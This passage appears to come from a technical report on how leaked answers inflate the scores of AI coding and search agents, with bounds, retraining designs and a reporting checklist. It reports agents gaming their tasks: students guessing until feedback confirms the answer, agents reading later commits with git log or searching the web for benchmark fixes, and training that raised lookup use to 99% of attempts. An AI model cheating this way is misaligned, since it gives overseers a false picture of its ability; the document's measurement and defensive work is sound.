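$R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $N_t$ is the number of feedback requests from step $t$ onwards. The best setting is $\rho = 0.8$. If the student makes two requests and answers correctly, the steps after the second request earn 1, the second request and the steps between the two earn 0.8, and the first request and everything before it earn 0.64. The student is therefore rewarded most for answers it finds alone, but it still learns from problems it would otherwise have failed. The feedback is not a training target, so the student doesn't learn to write it.

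The discount had a clear effect on 200 questions that Chen and colleagues took from the training data:

| Training | Score with feedback available | Unaided score | Attempts that used feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no feedback | – | 46.5% | – |
| Feedback, no discount | 88.0% | 47.0% | 100% |
| Feedback, $\rho = 0.8$ | 50.5% | 51.0% | 4% |

Without the discount, the student requested feedback more than six times per attempt and scored barely higher without it than a student that had never received feedback. Reporting its score with feedback would overstate its unaided ability by 41 points. With the discount, the student learned to work without feedback.

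When tested without feedback on seven question-answering benchmarks, models trained with the reward alone averaged 44.7%, those trained with undiscounted feedback averaged 46.1%, and those trained with discounted feedback averaged 48.5%. Chen and colleagues tried three discounts on the same benchmarks, so the best one's score may be slightly inflated, but the other two also beat undiscounted feedback.

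The feedback can still reveal the answer. A program removes exact matches to the reference answer, and the model that writes the feedback is told to avoid equivalent wording. But every reply shows whether the draft was right, so a student can keep guessing until it is.

One of the published examples shows a more specific leak. The question asks for the name of the area where a crop is grown at a particular time, and the reference answer is "growing season". The student found definitions of both "growing season" and "growing region", and chose the second, which fits the question better. It then received feedback that wrongly described the question as asking about a period of time. The student tried "growing season" in a second request, received confirmation, and gave it as the final answer, which earns full credit.

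No exact-match filter could catch this, because the feedback contains none of the words in the answer. In the unaided run, the agent answered "field", which the benchmark also marks wrong. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may reveal details of the answer without copying it, and leave measuring such leaks to future work. The discount can't prevent them, because it lowers credit only for feedback requests and the steps before them, so a final answer that uses the leaked information still earns the full reward.

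## How can the effect on a benchmark score be bounded?

A developer can check a random sample of training trajectories to estimate an upper bound on the share that leak answers. An upper bound on the points that leaked answers add to a benchmark score has to be calculated separately, from the number of test tasks whose solutions the agent could have seen. Neither bound shows how the agent would have scored after training without leaks, and estimating that score requires training a second agent.

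### The share of trajectories that leak

Suppose a developer checks 300 randomly chosen trajectories and finds no leaks. If a share $p$ of all trajectories leaked, the chance of finding none would be $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%$$

This limit assumes that the detector catches every leak. If the detector's recall is 60%, the limit has to be divided by 0.6, which gives about 1.7%. If the detector catches only 10% of the cases where a teacher silently follows the answer, the limit for those cases is about 10%.

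The limit also assumes that the trajectories are independent. If the sample contains three attempts at each of 100 tasks, and a careless hint affects all three attempts at a task, the effective sample size is 100. The limit then rises to 3.0%, or 4.9% with 60% recall.

Ye and Lin (2026) faced this problem in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* with agents that extract values from electronics datasheets. They built a detector for correct answers that an agent reached without properly consulting the datasheet, and it raised no false alarms on 207 sound extractions. If all 207 are independent, the 95% upper limit on the detector's false-alarm rate is 1.4%. The limit rises to 4.0% if only the 74 combinations of model and question behind those extractions are independent, and to about 11% if only the 25 questions are.

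Even a reliable 1% limit on leaked trajectories doesn't limit their effect on the score. In the *Arctic-SWE* run, reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that used a lookup from about 5% to 99%. Conversely, when Zou and colleagues gave the teacher only the key that the game would accept, every hint leaked the answer, but training didn't change the student's unaided score.

### The points that exposed answers can add

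Call a test task exposed if the agent trained on its solution or can look it up during the test. Let $q$ be the share of test tasks that are exposed, and $c$ the agent's unaided success rate on them. With the answers available, its success rate on those tasks is $a$. On the remaining tasks its success rate is $u$ either way. Then

$$\text{reported score} = (1-q)\,u + q\,a, \qquad \text{unaided score} = (1-q)\,u + q\,c$$

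The inflation is the difference between them. Since $a$ can't exceed 1,

$$\text{inflation} = q\,(a-c) \;\le\; q\,(1-c)$$

If 8% of the tasks are exposed and the agent would solve 42% of those unaided, exposure can inflate the score by at most $0.08 \times 0.58$, or 4.6 percentage points. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, 40 would be exposed. The agent would solve about 17 of these unaided, so exposure could add at most the other 23.

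The estimate of $c$ is uncertain. Solving 17 of 40 tasks gives a 95% lower limit of about 30% for $c$, which raises the bound to about 5.6 points. A developer with no estimate can set $c$ to zero, which gives a bound of 8 points. The success rate on unexposed tasks is a poor substitute for an estimate of $c$ because the exposed tasks may be harder.

For solutions that an agent looks up, the developer can measure $c$ fairly easily by blocking access and rerunning the tasks. For memorised solutions, $c$ is harder to measure because the developer can't simply remove them from the model, and would need an otherwise similar agent that had not trained on them.

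*Glasseek* gives enough detail about its five web-search agents to compare the bound with a measured drop. Here $q$ is the share of attempts in which the agent sought benchmark material.

| Agent | $q$ | $c$, with the material blocked | Bound, in points | Measured drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 46.5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 62.2% | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
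| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 51.9% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 76.2% | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The bound holds for all five agents. It is fairly tight for Agents-A1, which answered nearly all the affected questions correctly when it had access. But the bound covers only the lookups that the audit detected and leaves out memorised answers. GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching. Treating those questions as exposed would give a bound of 28 points without an estimate of $c$, which is too loose to be much use.

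*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a harsher correction for base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. It counts every leaked example as a failure and keeps the total number of examples the same, which amounts to setting $c$ to zero. These are averages over 20 benchmark entries:

| Model | Reported | Leaked examples counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.17 | 68.55 |
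| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 77.95 | 76.48 |

The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. Its score on the programming benchmark HumanEval falls from 100% to 3.66%. The lower score almost certainly understates its ability, because it could probably have solved some of the leaked problems anyway. If the audit found every leaked example, and exposure never made an answer worse, each model's unaided average lies between the values in its two columns. ERNIE's range contains the ranges of all the others, so its lead is unreliable, but the correction doesn't prove that it is the weakest.

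### When the exposure bound fails

The bound assumes that exposure does not affect the agent's performance on the other tasks. This is reasonable for memorised solutions, since remembering the fix for one bug rarely helps with an unrelated one. The assumption fails if the agent has learned to look up fixes in general.

Suppose an agent's unaided success rate is 42%, and its developer finds that the training data contained solutions to 8% of the test tasks. The developer calculates a bound of 4.6 points. If training also taught the agent to search the project's history, and every test container still holds the later commits, the agent can find the fixes for the other tasks too. The exposed share is then 100%, and the bound is 58 points.

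The developer can restore the smaller bound by closing the history, which leaves only the memorised tasks exposed. Otherwise, $q$ has to include every task whose solution the agent can access. The *Glasseek* figures avoid this problem for detected web lookups because they count what the agents did during the test, whatever their training data contained.

The bound also covers only the difference between an agent's reported score and its own unaided score. If leaked demonstrations taught the agent to guess instead of investigating, both scores would fall, and the inflation could be zero.

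### Retraining without the leak

To estimate how a leak changed the agent, a developer can remove the flagged trajectories, retrain the same starting model, and compare the two trained agents when neither is given answers. Deleting trajectories without replacing them also makes the training set smaller. The remaining tasks may be easier on average too, because developers reveal answers mostly on hard tasks.

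A better comparison replaces each flagged trajectory with a clean one for the same task. If no clean trajectory exists, the developer can drop that task from both training sets, though the result then applies less well to hard tasks. Alternatively, the developer can remove the same number of unflagged trajectories of similar difficulty from the original set and train a control student on the rest.

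The two students should train on the same number of trajectories to test whether clean ones are better individually. Clean trajectories may take more computing time to produce, so a developer choosing between the methods should also compare students whose datasets took the same computing time to build.

The closest published experiment is in *From Patches to Trajectories*, where removing the groundedness check lowered the larger student's unaided score by 7.2 points. Leakage may account for only part of that drop. The teacher, scaffold, pool of issues and training recipe stayed the same. The paper's controls for data size and computing time apply to a different comparison, between the full method and conventional demonstrations, so they don't help explain the drop.

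*daVinci-Env* (2026), which introduced the OpenSWE collection, describes a filter that removed all trajectories in which the agent ran `git pull`, a command that fetches newer commits, to prevent the student from learning to cheat. Retraining the student with those trajectories left in would show how much the filter matters.

That filter is also narrow. An agent can use `git log` or `git show` to read later commits already in its container, and *Arctic-SWE* found that OpenSWE containers included them. The selection rule may make this leakage worse. The developers ran the teacher four times on each task and kept the successful attempts only if one or two of the four succeeded. On a task that the teacher usually fails, the successful attempt may be the one that found the fix in those later commits.

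### Test tasks that the agent has not seen

Retraining is more informative if both students take two tests, one with tasks from the training set and one with new tasks. In this invented example, the students trained on the same tasks:

| Demonstrations | Tasks repeated from training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked | 52% | 40% |
| Clean | 46% | 41% |

The leaked student is six points ahead on repeated tasks and one point behind on new ones. The leak's extra contribution to inflation is therefore

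$$(52-46) - (40-41) = 7 \text{ points}$$

Clean demonstrations also end in correct solutions, so the clean student's 46% may be inflated too. The calculation estimates only what the leak added. It also cancels any difference in difficulty between the two tests, as long as the difference affects both students equally.

The new tasks can come from projects that don't appear in the training data or from dates after the model's training data ends. The starting model can't have memorised the fixes for later tasks. But those tasks may be harder, so a lower score on them is evidence of inflation only if a clean student's score drops less.

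SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks come from 11 Python repositories that its developers kept separate from those in SWE-bench, according to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024). The student models in *From Patches to Trajectories* trained on SWE-Gym, so their demonstrations did not contain solutions to the SWE-bench tasks used to test them. Their starting models may have been trained on the SWE-bench projects earlier, but that applies equally to the students being compared.

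*R2E-Gym* (2025) also excludes whole projects. Its developers trained only on tasks from the 10 repositories that don't overlap with SWE-bench. The OpenSWE developers instead removed individual tasks that appear in SWE-bench Verified. This is a weaker precaution, because the same bug can appear under another name, and a different task from the same project may involve the same code.

When some overlap remains, a developer can report each affected task. *MindForge* (2026) compared the 562 repositories behind its training environments with those behind its test benchmarks. Five overlapped, affecting 17 test tasks. The paper lists the result for every one before and after training:

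| Benchmark | Overlapping tasks | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 14 | 11 | 12 |

Only one result changed, so the overlap can explain little of any improvement on these benchmarks. The test tasks also started from different commits than the training environments, and training did not use the test tasks' reference solutions.

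### Closed access and repeated runs

A developer can estimate how much lookups add to a score by testing the same trained agent with and without access to the web and repository history, as Cursor did in its audit of SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Serve* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work on software that serves language models to users, illustrates why access should be closed by default. Its developers tested three GPT-5.6 models at three levels of reasoning effort with the network open. The agents contacted outside websites in all nine runs, and all three models retrieved material from the original fix. The developers isolated the network in all their other evaluations.

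For the main results, they ran each of 11 agent configurations three times and calculated a 95% interval as

$$\bar r \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $s$ is the standard deviation of the three scores. With only three runs, this interval is too narrow. The estimate of $s$ is so uncertain that the multiplier should be about 4.30, from the t-distribution. For scores of 40%, 42% and 44%, the interval should be 42% plus or minus 5.0 points, instead of 2.3.

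Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, which found that detecting a two-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and a one-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs. At that rate, it would take about 56 runs to confirm a gain of 0.8 points, the smallest on that benchmark in the size-matched comparison of *From Patches to Trajectories*.

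Students trained on identical data can score differently because training shuffled the examples differently, and retesting the same students doesn't measure this variation. A developer comparing leaked and clean data should therefore train several students on each and include that variation in the interval. For a drop as large as 7.2 points, this may matter more than retesting one student from each group.

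Choosing the checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) that scores highest on the test tasks also biases the reported score upward, even if no answer leaked. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found. The highest of the ten scores will be about 2.3 points above the true level on average.

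Zou and colleagues reduced this bias by averaging three consecutive checkpoints, but they still reported the best such average on the evaluation tasks. The bias makes training look more effective than it was, because an untrained model has no checkpoints to choose from. It would largely cancel out in a comparison between a student trained on leaked answers and a clean one if the developer tested the same number of checkpoints for each. Choosing the checkpoint on separate validation tasks removes the bias.

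### Dating design choices against a leak

Fixing a leak and rerunning the test may not be enough, because the leak can influence how researchers design the test. Ye and Lin found two leaks in the prompts for their datasheet benchmark. Their program inserted each question's full specification into the prompt, including the expected value, the source text and the marking tolerance. The descriptions of many questions also contained the answer.

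They fixed both leaks on 18 May 2026 by allowing only listed fields into the prompt and rewriting the descriptions. They added 12 automatic tests to stop the leaks from returning, and ran the whole evaluation again. They then used the project's history to date each design choice:

| Design choice | Date in 2026 | Made before or after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, required answer strings and confidence thresholds | 5–12 May | Before |
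| Rules for classifying failures | 6 May | Before |
| Rules for detecting answers reached without proper checks | 22 May | After |
| Withholding measurement tools until the agent submits its answer | 5 June | After |

Choices made before the fix remain suspect. Ye and Lin point out that "a threshold chosen because leaky runs passed it stays contaminated after a re-run".

They therefore asked a second annotator, who had not seen any of the runs, to work out the required answer strings again from the datasheets. The two versions agreed on 21 of 25 questions after allowing for differences in notation. They differed on two, one because of units and the other apparently because the annotator made a copying error. The annotator left the remaining two unanswered. This is good evidence that the leak did not distort the answer strings, but it could still have affected which questions were chosen,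 because nobody repeated that step.

The annotator's instructions for the check leaked part of the answer to one question, because they used "1.7" as a formatting example. Ye and Lin found this only while preparing the benchmark for release, and they reported it.

### A leak in the control condition

A leak can also hide a real effect. *Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) tested whether agents recover from errors better when a program's error message includes a machine-readable correction. The control condition gave the same diagnosis in plain English, without the correction. In an early version, the two conditions roughly tied.

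The control messages also revealed the correction. For example, when an agent converting a recipe had to use a particular certified flour, the plain-English message named the brand. After Canedo and Chethan removed such details, the gap still didn't widen as expected. Further checks showed that the task prompts also contained notes describing the correct solution, which helped the agent in every condition.

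These are the success rates with both leaks removed, from 30 attempts per cell:

| Model | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 96.7% | 36.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 86.7% | 40.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 63.3% | 13.3 points |

The difference for GPT-4o mini could easily be due to chance. The evidence for the other two is somewhat weaker than the reported significance tests suggest, because each set of 30 attempts is three runs on the same ten tasks.

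A retraining experiment could understate the harm from leakage if the supposedly clean teacher worked in a container that still held the fix, because its demonstrations might leak the answer too. Researchers should therefore run the same leak checks on both training sets.

Canedo and Chethan also published a program that collects the known corrections, searches for them in every task field the agent can see, and stops the evaluation if it finds one. Running this check before an experiment is safer than waiting for a surprising result, because a researcher may stop looking for leaks once the result matches the hypothesis.

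### Baselines with no information and full information

Some tests give the agent a legitimate source of information that may reveal too much. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ask a simulated user to clarify vague requests for data. A request for "the top earners", for instance, doesn't specify how many people to list or what counts as earnings. A separate model then writes the database query. Keeping that model fixed makes it easier to see how the agent's questions affected the result.

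On one of their six datasets, with a simulated user that gave only fixed answers, the success rates were:

| Information available | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The request only | 26.3% |
| The request and answers to the agent's questions | 66.7% |
| The request and every clarification | 86.2% |

The conversation added 40.4 points. In a similar test where the simulated user might leak, the gain over the first row would be the most the leak could have contributed, as long as the legitimate answers didn't lower the score. The last row shows how well the query-writing model does when it has all the information it is supposed to have.

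To separate leaks from legitimate help, Ghoroghchian and colleagues define leakage as

$$\text{Leak} = J(\pi, O) - J(\pi, O^\star)$$

Here $J$ is the success rate, $\pi$ is the agent's way of asking questions, $O$ is the simulated user and $O^\star$ is an ideal user who reveals only what a real one would. Measuring this directly could require people to answer the agent's questions. They therefore approximate it by replacing the simulated user's replies with reference replies, but keep the part that decides which clarifications a question should receive.

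They tested this measure by showing the correct database query to a language model that played the user. Estimated leakage rose by up to 7.1 points, although one dataset showed no detectable change.

Another check, similar to a placebo, gives the agent an unrelated request while the simulated user keeps the original one, so few of the agent's questions should earn a clarification. On one dataset, the agent still received credit for 70.9% of the clarifications when Gemma-3-27B played the user, compared with 9.9% when Qwen3-14B did. When the agent had the correct request, its success rate was also higher with Gemma (69.3%) than with Qwen (57.7%). Some of that 11.6-point difference may come from Gemma giving credit too freely, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect.

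### A reporting checklist

A report on an agent trained with access to answers should include:

- whether the answer was available in the prompt, tools or environment for each score
- the number of trajectories checked for leaks, the number of separate tasks they came from, the detector's recall and the resulting upper limit
- the share of test tasks exposed through training or lookups, the estimate of $c$ and the bound $q(1-c)$
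- any overlap between training and test projects, with the result for each affected task
- scores with web and history access open and closed
- the tasks, data size and computing time behind each student in a retraining comparison
- the number of training runs and test runs, with intervals
- the rule for choosing a checkpoint and the tasks used to choose it
- the date of each leak fix and the design choices made before it
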